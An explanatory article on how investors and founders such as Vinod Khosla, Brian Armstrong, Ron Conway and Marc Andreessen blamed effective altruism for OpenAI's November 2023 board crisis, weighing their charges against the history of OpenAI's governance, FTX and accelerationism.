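# What investors and founders said against effective altruism after the OpenAI board crisis

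## The OpenAI board, effective altruism and the five days in November 2023

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that a group of Oxford philosophers began around 2009. Its members use evidence and reasoning to work out how money and careers can do the most good. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Two of the four directors who fired him had held posts in effective altruist organisations, and within days prominent investors and founders were blaming the movement for the crisis. Altman had his job back in less than a week, but the argument about effective altruism continued into 2026.

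### Effective altruism and its opponents

The effective altruism movement existed before it had that name. In October 2011 William MacAskill, then a doctoral student at Oxford, wrote to colleagues at 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation he had co-founded, that they needed a word for people like themselves. They had been using "do-gooder", which he thought "sucks". According to Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023), he and more than a dozen others then tried combinations of words such as "effective", "rational" and "altruism".

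Much of the movement's reasoning relies on expected value, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. The journalist Karen Hao gives an early example in *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book *Empire of AI* (2025). MacAskill argued in 2013 that a graduate could do forty times more good by getting rich and giving the money away than by working for a charity, advice that became known as "earning to give". The rich graduate might pay for two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one the graduate would have joined, which would do twenty times as much good. If half the good from the charity job would have happened anyway, the multiple doubles to forty. Hao calls the numbers arbitrary, while MacAskill called them conservative.

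The same reasoning led effective altruists to rank causes by how large a problem is, how easily money can reduce it and how much others neglect it. By 2018 MacAskill and others had converged on three causes: global health (malaria nets are the standard example), factory farming, and existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. MacAskill and his colleagues counted pandemics, nuclear war and uncontrolled AI among the existential risks. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent every later generation from existing, so by this reasoning even a small cut in its probability is enormously valuable. Some effective altruists conclude that protecting future generations is a leading moral priority, a view known as longtermism. Many others give to malaria charities for reasons that don't depend on longtermism.

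Funding from two big donors then shifted part of the movement towards AI. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna set up a foundation to give away most of their fortune. In 2011 it partnered with GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky had co-founded. The partnership grew into Open Philanthropy, which became the largest funder of AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The second donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who said that MacAskill had persuaded him over lunch to earn to give. At the start of 2022 he announced a fund that would distribute between $100 million and $1 billion that year. Hao cites estimates that EA-backed funding for AI safety passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years.

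FTX collapsed in November 2022. Bankman-Fried had defrauded its customers of billions of dollars, and a jury convicted him in early November 2023, as Gulf Times noted, about two weeks before OpenAI's board acted. The damage to effective altruism went beyond losing a donor, since he had been a trustee of the US branch of the Centre for Effective Altruism until 2019. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who covers AI, recalled in Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* that effective altruists who resigned from Bankman-Fried's trading firm in 2018 had warned the centre not to trust him, but that he had stayed on its board. Many people in the technology industry stopped using the effective altruist label. When the OpenAI story broke, the comparison with FTX was easy to make. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, opened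 with the two Sams, Bankman-Fried and Altman.

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc and pronounced "ee-ack", takes its name from effective altruism, which it opposes. It started largely as an online joke mocking effective altruism and became a position in its own right. Its supporters hold that technological progress is good and that people have a moral duty to speed it up as much as possible, especially in AI. Hao reports that people in the industry came to call the two camps "Doomers and Boomers". "Doomer" is a hostile word for someone who thinks AI may well cause a catastrophe. "Decel", short for "decelerationist", is the accelerationists' hostile word for anyone who wants AI development slowed. "Decel" had spread beyond e/acc circles by the weekend of the firing, when Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wondered in a post whether OpenAI had suffered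 an "EA, decel, AI safety coup".

### Who controlled OpenAI

Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system as capable as a person across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. The founders had considered a venture-backed startup but, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, decided against it because they did not want a single for-profit company to hold such a technology. They set out to raise $1 billion, but within four years concluded that they would need several times that.

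In March 2019, OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could hold stakes and earn up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in. Anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so $50 million could return at most $5 billion. Later investors negotiated their own caps.

Investors did not get control of the company, which the nonprofit's board governed. The company's first legal duty was to OpenAI's charter, a published statement of principles. Every investor and employee signed an agreement accepting that the charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. The operating agreement, which the campaign Not For Private Gain has quoted, ranked the mission above "any obligation to generate a profit". Only a minority of directors could hold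 a financial stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

In an ordinary company, large investors have board seats, and shareholders can vote out directors whose decisions they dislike. OpenAI's investors had neither power. Microsoft had put in $13 billion but had no director on the board. *Sam Altman Officially Returns to OpenAI as CEO With New Board* (Crouse, 2023) reports that it held 49 per cent of the for-profit arm. The venture firms Sequoia Capital, Andreessen Horowitz and Tiger Global had no say either. *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023) quotes Karen Brenner of New York University's business school as saying that the directors "can essentially take decisions unilaterally".

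Khosla Ventures, whose founder Vinod Khosla became one of the board's critics, was OpenAI's first venture investor. Khosla later told Fortune (2026) that it invested $50 million in 2019 at a valuation of $1 billion, which works out at 5 per cent. Two weeks after the firing, he told an audience it was the largest initial investment he had made in forty years "by a factor of two", and Fortune (2023) observed that all of it had just been at risk. OpenAI's employees also had money at stake, as the firing derailed a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at $86 billion.

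The investors did have one kind of power that was not in the governance documents. OpenAI was losing money, ran on Microsoft's computers and would soon need more capital, so the board depended on its investors' continued funding even though it was free to ignore their wishes.

### The six directors and their ties to the movement

An effective altruist grant gave one of OpenAI's directors his seat in 2017. Open Philanthropy (2017) gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and in return its executive director, Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and took joint responsibility for overseeing safety and governance. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, and less from the research the money would fund. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was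 engaged to Amodei's sister. Karnofsky held the seat for some years. The blogger Scott Alexander, in a passage collected under the heading *Tasha McCauley*, writes that it later went to Helen Toner.

Karnofsky had left the board by November 2023. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had left that March, which shifted the board's balance away from business. Of the six remaining directors, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were OpenAI employees, and Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo were independent.

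Toner had clear ties to effective altruism. She worked at GiveWell in 2015 and 2016 and then at Open Philanthropy, where she advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI strategy. According to the profile *Who is Helen Toner*, she had previously described herself as an effective altruist. When she joined the board in September 2021, she was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group. Her background was public, and OpenAI (2021) mentioned Open Philanthropy when it announced her appointment. In the announcement, Brockman praised her "deep thinking around the long-term risks and effects of AI" and Altman praised her emphasis on safety.

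McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who also worked as a scientist at the RAND Corporation, had been an OpenAI director since at least March 2019. In 2021 she became a trustee of Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), a charity formerly called the Centre for Effective Altruism, as the cover of its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2023) shows. The charity's accounts (Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), 2024) record her resignation on 14 March 2024, so she sat on both boards throughout the crisis. According to the charity's notice, *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams*, she had wanted to leave about a year sooner but stayed to help the organisation through the aftermath of FTX. A discussion on the movement's online forum, *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors*, noted that she and Toner also both sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance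 of AI, a research organisation that began in Oxford.

D'Angelo's connection to effective altruism is disputed. He co-founded and runs the question-and-answer site Quora. During the week of the crisis, the news site Semafor wrote that he, like Toner and McCauley, had "deep ties to effective altruism", and so counted three of the six board seats for the movement. It gave three reasons: D'Angelo had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook, he sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company Asana, and he had voiced similar concerns about AI, for which Semafor gave no link. For a reply in Obsolete, Lovely asked long-standing effective altruists about D'Angelo, and none thought he was one of them. Lovely also searched the movement's forum and found 87 mentions of Toner, 24 of McCauley and none of D'Angelo. Forum mentions are a crude measure, since a private donor might never appear there. But a shared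 former employer and a seat on a software company's board are weak evidence that D'Angelo held the movement's beliefs, and Alexander also writes that he never explicitly identified with it.

Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, worried openly about AI that might escape human control. Semafor called his views "generally sympathetic to EA". Lovely answered that Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking would also qualify by that standard. Even Roberts, a critic of the movement, said only that Sutskever's affiliation was unclear, and no known membership, job or grant settles the question. Semafor's count left out Altman and Brockman. Altman had signed a public statement in May 2023 on the risk of extinction from AI, as had Sutskever and D'Angelo, so signing it is weak evidence of being an effective altruist.

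Two of the six directors therefore had documented ties to effective altruism, and both were among the four who voted to remove Altman. Before the firing, OpenAI had claimed that none of its directors were effective altruists. Lovely rejected that claim as firmly as he rejected Semafor's, and it is hard to defend because McCauley was then a trustee of the movement's central charity.

### From the firing to the return

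On Friday 17 November, four of the board's six directors, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, met without the knowledge of Brockman, the chairman, and dismissed Altman. The only reason given in OpenAI's public statement (2023) was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the directors in doing their job. The statement included no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board removed Brockman as chairman and meant to keep him at the company, but he resigned within hours. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, learned of the decision one minute before the public did.

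Altman's side began to organise at once. McCauley testified at a trial in May 2026 that she had heard Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them "There's been an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She was repeating what others had told the directors, and she was on one side of the dispute.

On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that the firing resulted from a breakdown in communication, not from "malfeasance" or anything in the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. Investors meanwhile discussed joining with Microsoft to threaten lawsuits and withhold computing power. *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023) collected reports as they came in, including one from The Verge that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and bring Altman back but then wavered past a five o'clock deadline.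 Altman and Brockman were already pitching a new company.

By Sunday the two men were back in OpenAI's offices for talks. Murati and other executives pressed for their return and for the directors to resign, but the directors refused. That evening they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. All four directors signed a memo standing by their decision to fire Altman, and readers posted its text in the forum thread *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*.

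The directors still gave no details, and other people offered conflicting explanations. Sutskever had told employees that the removal was needed to make sure OpenAI built AGI that benefits everyone, which some of them took to mean that Altman was moving too fast. Lightcap had ruled out safety as the reason. Shear ruled out "any specific disagreement on safety" and said the reasoning was completely different, but did not describe it. Platformer judged that the directors' silence had made Altman the hero of the story. Their silence also left outsiders to guess at a motive, and many chose effective altruism. Whether they were right depends on later evidence.

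The events of Monday the 20th decided the matter. Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research division and would take any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow. Staff circulated a letter threatening to go to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated both men. In it, they told the directors that their conduct had shown they "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI" (Silicon Republic). The published version had 599 signatures, and by the end of the day 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever signed too, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, as Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported that morning in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*. The letter is good evidence that the staff wanted Altman back, but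 weaker evidence about the merits of the firing, because the signatories knew no more about the board's reasons than anyone else and stood to lose the share sale.

The three directors still holding out settled late on Tuesday 21 November, San Francisco time (Gordon, 2023, *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*). Altman would return as chief executive under a new initial board of three: Bret Taylor, formerly co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, who kept his seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Altman and Brockman did not immediately rejoin it. OpenAI confirmed the arrangement on 29 November, and Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat. CNBC's *Sam Altman's back* noted that people with long careers in business and technology had replaced academics and researchers. The break with effective altruism was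 not complete, since Summers, according to Alexander, had said he believed in it.

The capped-profit company lasted until October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the for-profit arm is now a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider its stated mission as well as its shareholders, and its investors hold ordinary shares with no cap on their returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors. At the time of the change it held 26 per cent of the shares and Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent. The foundation's board includes Altman, D'Angelo and Paul Christiano, who was advising Open Philanthropy when it gained a seat on OpenAI's board through a grant in 2017.

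## The charge that effective altruists are unfit to run companies

Vinod Khosla argued most fully that effective altruists should not be in charge of a company. His op-ed, *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in The Information, a technology news site, while Altman was still out of his job. Brian Armstrong of Coinbase and the investor Ron Conway attacked the board in shorter posts over the same few days. All three thought the directors had acted recklessly, but only Khosla explicitly blamed effective altruism.

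### Khosla's op-ed

Khosla was OpenAI's first venture investor, and the note under his name disclosed that his firm still had money in the company. It also described him as a co-founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems who had spent forty years in "the business of innovation". He wrote that the weekend's events illustrated a view he already held, that "the wrong boards can damage companies".

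Khosla argued that this was the wrong board because "fancy titles" can give people a false sense that they understand how entrepreneurs innovate. His example was Helen Toner's title, "Director of Strategy at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology". He thought her years of studying AI policy had not prepared her to judge a fast-growing company or the man running it.

Khosla wrote that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" and its "misapplication" could have delayed the benefits of AI, including free doctors for everyone and almost free tutors for every child. By calling it a religion, he suggested that the directors had followed a doctrine when they needed business judgement. His headline presented the setback as a fact, but in the text he wrote only that the directors "could have" caused one.

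Finally, he argued that the best companies are led by their founders, because founders "put everything on the line". He acknowledged that things go wrong and that "abuse happens", but said that "the benefits of good founders far outweigh the risks of bad ones".

Most of the argument depends on that claim, which describes a venture investor's finances well. Khosla Ventures could lose only the $50 million it invested and could gain up to $5 billion, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of the full payout would have been enough to break even on average. Across many such bets, the gains from a few excellent founders cover the losses from all the bad ones. But people who never invested get none of the founder's profits, and nothing limits what they can lose. A board, unlike an investor with a portfolio, has to decide whether one particular founder is good, and the average founder's record doesn't settle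 that.

How much an AI company might harm outsiders depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and Khosla thought one very unlikely. Two days before the firing, he dismissed existential risk on stage as "nonsensical" talk from academics with nothing better to do, according to Newcomer's *Cerebral Valley* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that in December he said the risk of sentient AI killing everyone was about the same as that of an asteroid strike, and told a conference that China was a far greater worry. Anyone who accepts those odds has little reason to want directors who can stop a founder on safety grounds. OpenAI's founders had given the nonprofit control because they took the danger more seriously than Khosla did.

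Khosla had not worried much about that control beforehand. On 21 November 2023, Semafor reported that he had told a conference a week earlier that people "get hung up on structure". The date fits the Cerebral Valley AI Summit of 15 November, where he spoke in the session recorded in Newcomer's *Two Titans on the Future of AI*, but he may have said it elsewhere. On 17 November, the structure allowed four directors to remove the chief executive without consulting any investors. Khosla could not fairly call this a hidden risk, since every investor had signed an agreement that put the charter first, but he could still be right that the directors used their power badly.

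### Armstrong's "if" and Conway's comparison with Apple

Armstrong posted less than 48 hours after the firing, according to CoinGape's *Coinbase CEO to OpenAI Board*. The directors had by then given no public reason beyond saying that Altman had lacked candour. "If this is really some EA, decel, AI safety coup," Armstrong wrote, as Roberts quoted him, then the board had "just torched $80B of value". He added that it had destroyed "a shining star of American capitalism" and that investors would sue it "to high heaven".

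CoinGape's headline left out Armstrong's "if" and had him telling the board "You Just 'Torched $80B of Value'". The "if" applied only to the blame, so Armstrong was confident about the damage but guessing about the role of effective altruism. If the firing had wiped out $80 billion, it would have done so whatever the directors believed, and the investors would have had the same grievance.

Conway, who founded the investment firm SV Angel, did not refer to effective altruism or AI safety in his statement on the firing, as quoted by Lichtenberg and Ivanova (2023) in *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman's firing the biggest tech scandal*. Late on the Friday, he called it "a Board coup that we have not seen the likes of since 1985", when Apple's directors pushed out Steve Jobs. He wrote that it was "shocking", "irresponsible" and unfair to Altman, Brockman and the people building OpenAI's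 products. Conway was not neutral. Altman later credited him and Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, with helping to save the company, according to Rogelberg (2025), in *Sam Altman says Airbnb's CEO and a 'legendary' VC saved OpenAI*.

The Apple comparison weakens the argument that effective altruism was the problem, because Apple's dispute in 1985 was commercial. The Lisa and Macintosh computers had sold worse than expected, and Jobs fell out with John Sculley, the Pepsi executive he had recruited to help run the company. They took the quarrel to the board, which sided with Sculley. Jobs left and founded Next, then returned when Apple bought it in 1997. If this is the nearest precedent, directors with ordinary business motives also remove founders and come to regret it.

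Investors also guessed at explanations other than effective altruism. One venture capitalist suggested to Beltran (2023), in *OpenAI's investors are trying to bring Sam Altman back*, that somebody might have orchestrated the firing to get rid of OpenAI's unusual structure. Beltran described this as "just musing", and nothing since has supported it.

The Wall Street Journal reported during the week of the crisis that Altman had called effective altruism an "incredibly flawed movement". He appears to have said so before the board fired him, so the remark is evidence of his opinion of the movement but not of why he lost his job.

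### A stronger version of the charge

None of these men set out the general argument in full, but it is easy to reconstruct. Directors with no money in a company lose nothing when it fails. If they also believe that some things matter far more than the company's survival, they may see its destruction as acceptable, or even as their duty. They will then use drastic powers too readily, and owners who object will have trouble changing their minds, because the directors already expect owners to put profit first.

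The best evidence for this charge comes from the letter OpenAI's staff wrote to the board. They alleged that the directors had told the company's executives that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The staff opposed the board by then, but their allegation is specific and describes exactly the attitude one would expect if the charge were true.

Semafor's journalists also accused the movement of inexperience, writing of its "strange detachment from practical expertise" and saying its followers seemed "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms". The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, published *Effective Altruism Contributed To The Fiasco At OpenAI* before Altman had returned. The article suggested that the real story might be the board's worries about AI safety, and traced those worries to the movement's "outsized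 influence" in Silicon Valley.

### Did the directors owe investors anything?

An ordinary board that knowingly let a company collapse would be failing its shareholders, but OpenAI's directors answered to a nonprofit, whose website described its purpose as benefiting "humanity, not OpenAI investors". In *OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing*, Tong, Hu and Godoy asked law professors what this meant for investors who wanted to sue. Minor Myers of the University of Connecticut said that there was "nobody exactly who is in the seat of an injured investor". Nonprofit directors must act with care and must not enrich themselves, but they still have a lot of freedom over decisions such as who runs the company.

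Paul Weitzel of the University of Nebraska thought OpenAI's directors might have even more protection than most, because the operating business was a limited liability company, whose founding agreement can limit what its managers owe to investors. Even if someone found a way to sue, he said, it would be a "weak case", because the law lets companies make business decisions that go wrong. He had the same precedent in mind as Conway but drew the opposite lesson, that "you can fire visionary founders."

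Most of the venture firms had invested in OpenAI through a $300 million tender offer in April 2023, an arranged purchase of shares from existing holders, which valued the company at $29 billion. The deal gave them a portion of future profits but "no actual control", according to Mathews (2023) in *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table*.

Even the most damaging line in the staff letter, that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with its mission, was close to company policy. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first. A company that makes this promise does not treat its own survival as its highest goal. Altman led OpenAI under that charter for years, so the idea did not originate with a few effective altruists on the board.

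This refutes the complaint that the directors should have put the investors' money first, but it doesn't show that they served the mission well. By the Monday, Altman and Brockman were due to join Microsoft, and almost the whole staff was threatening to follow them. If they had gone, the nonprofit would have controlled a nearly empty company, while the same people built the same technology for an ordinary corporation with no charter and no cap on profits. By the directors' own standard, that would probably have been worse than keeping Altman. They seem to have had no plan for it, and they didn't give the staff or Microsoft a reason to take their side. Garrison Lovely, who defended the movement in Obsolete, also thought that they had "botched" the firing. Critics therefore have a good case that the board was incompetent, even without the argument about shareholder value.

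### The lawsuits and the $80 billion

No investors sued the directors, but some firms had been serious about suing. Mathews' sources expected several of them to contribute to the cost, though it was unclear what a suit would allege, and Beltran wrote that she would not blame them. Then the directors agreed to take Altman back, which left the investors with little to sue over. Armstrong's prediction was therefore never properly tested, although the law professors' answers suggest that the investors would have lost.

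Elon Musk made the opposite complaint in the best-known lawsuit over OpenAI's direction. In 2024 he sued the company and Altman, alleging that they had put profit ahead of AI safety and broken the founding agreement. In May 2026 a jury decided for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late.

Nobody had yet paid for shares at a valuation as high as Armstrong's $80 billion. His figure was close to the $86 billion valuation in the planned sale of employees' shares, but that sale had not closed. Only seven months earlier, the venture firms had bought in at $29 billion. According to Tong and colleagues, those firms feared losing the hundreds of millions of dollars they had invested.

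Some of OpenAI's value would have moved to Microsoft rather than been lost. Microsoft's shares rose nearly 2 per cent to a record close of $377.44 on the Monday it announced it was hiring Altman, adding more than $50 billion to the value of a company worth almost $3 trillion. That gain is only a rough measure of that value, because share prices change for many reasons and Microsoft also stood to lose on its own investment in OpenAI. But it suggests that traders expected much of what made OpenAI valuable to follow Altman to Microsoft. Khosla Ventures would have had no claim on anything he built there.

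The investors did very well in the end. Social Life Magazine's *OpenAI Boardroom Drama* gives the company's value in 2026 as $730 billion, more than eight times the valuation that the firing had put at risk. Because that growth came after the board reversed its decision, it shows only that the five days of chaos did no lasting damage to the company's value, not that firing Altman was harmless.

### Who had experience, and who had money at risk

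Khosla's description of a policy expert out of her depth fits Toner better than it fits the four people who voted as a group. Lovely pointed out in Obsolete that two of them, D'Angelo and Sutskever, held senior posts at multibillion-dollar companies they had helped start. Their ties to effective altruism were also shallow. McCauley had close ties to the movement, but she was a technology entrepreneur.

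Sutskever's vote is the hardest to fit into Khosla's account. Without it, and with Altman and Brockman voting against, the board would have split three to three. Khosla wanted founders to lead companies and boards to trust them, but OpenAI's founders were divided. Lovely asked sarcastically whether the two effective altruists had infected the other directors with their inexperience, and called it "a stretch" to put most of the blame on the movement. But he conceded that effective altruists would benefit from more respect for experience and more contact with the wider world.

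The board's size may have mattered as much as anyone's beliefs. Lichtenberg and Ivanova noted that three directors had stepped down earlier in 2023: Reid Hoffman; Shivon Zilis, a director of Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former Texas congressman. The remaining six did not replace them. On a board of nine, the four votes that removed Altman would have been one short of a majority. Leaving a third of the seats empty at a company growing this fast was poor governance, and Altman and Brockman shared responsibility for it as directors.

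The argument about money is weaker than it looks, because Altman had no shares in OpenAI either. If having no financial stake made the directors careless with the company, it should have made him careless too, but none of his defenders said it had. OpenAI had also deliberately kept most of its directors from holding financial stakes. Having money in a company makes people attentive to its survival, but it can also make them forgiving of a chief executive who is making them rich. Khosla, Microsoft and the employees waiting to sell their shares had financial reasons to want Altman back, whatever he had or hadn't told his board.

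### FTX as the first warning

FTX and OpenAI, two companies with links to effective altruism, had fallen into crisis almost exactly a year apart, which made their failures look like a pattern. The investor David Sacks said on the *All-In* podcast, which he co-hosts, that the OpenAI debacle would "put the nail in the coffin" of the movement. In January 2024, *Effective altruism promises the greatest impact* (Vanham, 2024) treated both cases as governance failures by the movement's champions in business.

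People inside the movement were the first to worry about FTX. In November 2022, days after FTX collapsed, Dustin Moskovitz, the donor behind Open Philanthropy, blamed Bankman-Fried's effective altruist mindset for the exchange's troubles (Beaty and Gamboa, 2022, *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried's 'effective altruism' mindset for FTX troubles*).

That mindset could plausibly ruin a company. Suppose a bet doubles a company's money with a probability of 51 per cent and loses all of it otherwise. Each bet has an expected gain of 2 per cent, so someone who cares only about expected value will take it, then bet the winnings again. After ten rounds the expected gain is about 22 per cent, but the chance that any money is left is roughly 1 in 840. Most owners would refuse, because losing everything hurts them far more than doubling their fortune helps. A person who means to give all the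 money away may not feel that difference, since the thousandth malaria net does about as much good as the first. Bankman-Fried defended taking bets like this in a 2022 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. The reasoning can't excuse his gambling with customers' money at FTX, but it does mean that the worry about effective altruists running companies has some basis.

If effective altruism endangered OpenAI at all, it did so for a different reason than at Bankman-Fried's company. He risked his company to make it bigger, while the critics accused OpenAI's directors of risking theirs to make it safer. The two cases could share an indifference to whether the company survives, but the evidence for that at OpenAI is mostly one line in a hostile letter. Roberts, who compared the two cases in his opening sentence, was more cautious later in the piece. He called Bankman-Fried's high-minded talk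 "flimflam to justify robbing people", but found OpenAI "more complicated" and said it was hard to know how much effective altruism had contributed.

Nobody at FTX could restrain its founder. Staff at his trading firm had tried to force him out in 2018, but they lacked the power to do it and resigned. Lovely wrote that effective altruism was now "taking heat for an almost inverted situation", in which OpenAI's board had power over its chief executive and used it.

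In *Against learning from dramatic events*, Scott Alexander, who belongs to the movement, listed the lessons that people had urged on it after FTX. They said that companies need strong boards, that a star chief executive's deceptive behaviour should be called out quickly, even without a "smoking gun", and that people caught in a scandal should stay quiet until a good lawyer advises otherwise. A year after FTX collapsed, OpenAI's directors did something close to all of this when they removed a chief executive whom they thought dishonest, published no proof and said almost nothing in public. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Toner later accused Altman of repeated dishonesty. Applying the lessons of FTX at OpenAI contributed to the directors losing their jobs, and their silence was probably their worst mistake.

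The FTX charge is partly right. Leading effective altruists misjudged a founder who shared their beliefs and was giving them money, even after the staff who resigned had warned them. This was a real failure of governance, but it came from trusting a founder too much, so criticizing the movement for it is hard to reconcile with Khosla's argument that boards should trust founders more. Investors with money at risk did no better. Sequoia Capital, which also backed OpenAI, had put more than $200 million into FTX and wrote it all off.

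### What Jaan Tallinn conceded

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an investor in AI startups, supports effective altruism and has given millions to nonprofits linked to it. He told Semafor that the crisis "highlights the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes", and that the world should not rely on such governance "working as intended". Semafor presented him as questioning the merits of running companies on the movement's philosophy.

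That presentation overstated what Tallinn said. He made a substantial concession when he described OpenAI's governance as motivated by effective altruism and said it could not be trusted to hold. But his criticism was about the strength of the arrangement. He did not say that the directors had the wrong aims, that AI was safe or that founders should have a free hand.

The key word in Tallinn's statement is "voluntary". OpenAI had chosen its own restraints, and they failed within five days once the staff, the investors and Microsoft all opposed them. Someone who fears powerful AI can conclude that the restraints should be set by laws, which employees can't overturn by threatening to resign. Khosla concluded from the same events that the board had been the danger.

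## The charge that effective altruism is opposed to technical progress

Khosla objected to the people on OpenAI's board. Marc Andreessen, whose venture firm Andreessen Horowitz had also invested in the company, objected more broadly to people who want AI slowed down. He thought they were holding back progress in general, and that others would die as a result. If he is right, effective altruists are doing harm by a standard they accept, the number of lives saved.

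### Andreessen's posts and his manifesto

On Saturday 18 November, the day after the firing, Andreessen posted "E/acc!" on X. Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, found the posts he shared that weekend more explicit than the ones he wrote. One came from a thread that traced back to Matt Parlmer, founder of the Michigan company General Fabrication. Parlmer told "doomer people" that they had "shot your shot with this ridiculous stunt" and would be unwelcome in polite company for some time. Beff Jezos, an account belonging to one of e/acc's founders, replied to Parlmer with advice for other companies: "Make sure your board is e/acc-friendly rather than EA-inclined".

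None of these posts explained why their authors objected to slowing AI down, but Andreessen had explained his own objection a month earlier in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October 2023. He called AI a "universal problem solver" and wrote that medicine was "in the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together. He wrote, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," and described deaths that AI could have prevented as "a form of murder".

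Andreessen did not mention effective altruism in the manifesto, but he did mention existential risk, one of its main concerns. Under the heading "The Enemy", he put it first in a list of names for what he described as a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology and life, ahead of "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "de-growth". He insisted that his enemies were bad ideas and not bad people, which is hard to reconcile with an accusation of murder. At the end he named his "patron saints", who included Adam Smith and the two anonymous founders of e/acc.

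Those founders had started e/acc with a late-night conversation on Twitter in May 2022, according to The Free Press, and that July they published a short creed that included the line "You cannot stop the acceleration". Guillaume Verdon, the engineer behind the Beff Jezos account, also wrote that "acceleration or death are the only two options", as Dodds reported in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*. These claims conflict, because if nobody can stop the acceleration, trying to stop it cannot kill anyone. Andreessen's version is more coherent, since he thought people could hold technology back and had already done so with nuclear power.

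### The victims of delay

The argument is better than the word "murder" makes it sound. If AI will one day cure a fatal disease, delaying the cure by a year means that a year's worth of patients die who would otherwise have lived. The nearly free tutors that Khosla wrote about would come too late for children who had already finished school. Delayed economic growth would most hurt people who are poor now. Society may eventually get all of these benefits, but the people who miss them lose them permanently.

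These victims are also easy to ignore, because nobody can name the patients who would have been saved by a drug that doesn't exist yet, whereas people hear about accidents. Officials and company directors therefore expect to be blamed for harm they allow, but rarely for benefits they delay. Andreessen thought this had happened with nuclear power. In 1973 President Nixon called for a thousand nuclear plants by 2000, but the country never built them. Andreessen blamed the precautionary principle, the idea that society should hold back a new technology until someone shows it is safe, and called the result perhaps the worst mistake in Western society in his lifetime.

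He also responded to the suspicion that he was only defending his investments, citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture about 2 per cent of the value it produces. If AI is similar, nearly all of the loss from delay falls on the public.

Effective altruists have particular reason to take this argument seriously, because their movement grew by pointing to preventable deaths that most donors overlook. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, told Dodds that he saw e/acc as a response to "the moral judgemental-ness of EAs", and as a comfort to highly paid researchers who want to feel like heroes. His explanation may account for the idea's popularity in San Francisco, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

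The day after Andreessen's manifesto came out, a columnist at Fortune (2023) tried to answer the charge by asking whether any serious person wanted to hold AI back in medical or scientific research, and why Andreessen had left out the people whom AI might kill. The first question is weaker than it looks, because if the most capable general systems are the ones that will find new cures, slowing them slows medicine as well, whatever anyone intends. Andreessen's argument does have the gap that the second question raises. He wrote that "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives", but to show that slowing down is wrong, he needed to compare the deaths from going too slowly with the deaths from going too fast, and he counted only the first.

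### How "decel" came to cover all technology

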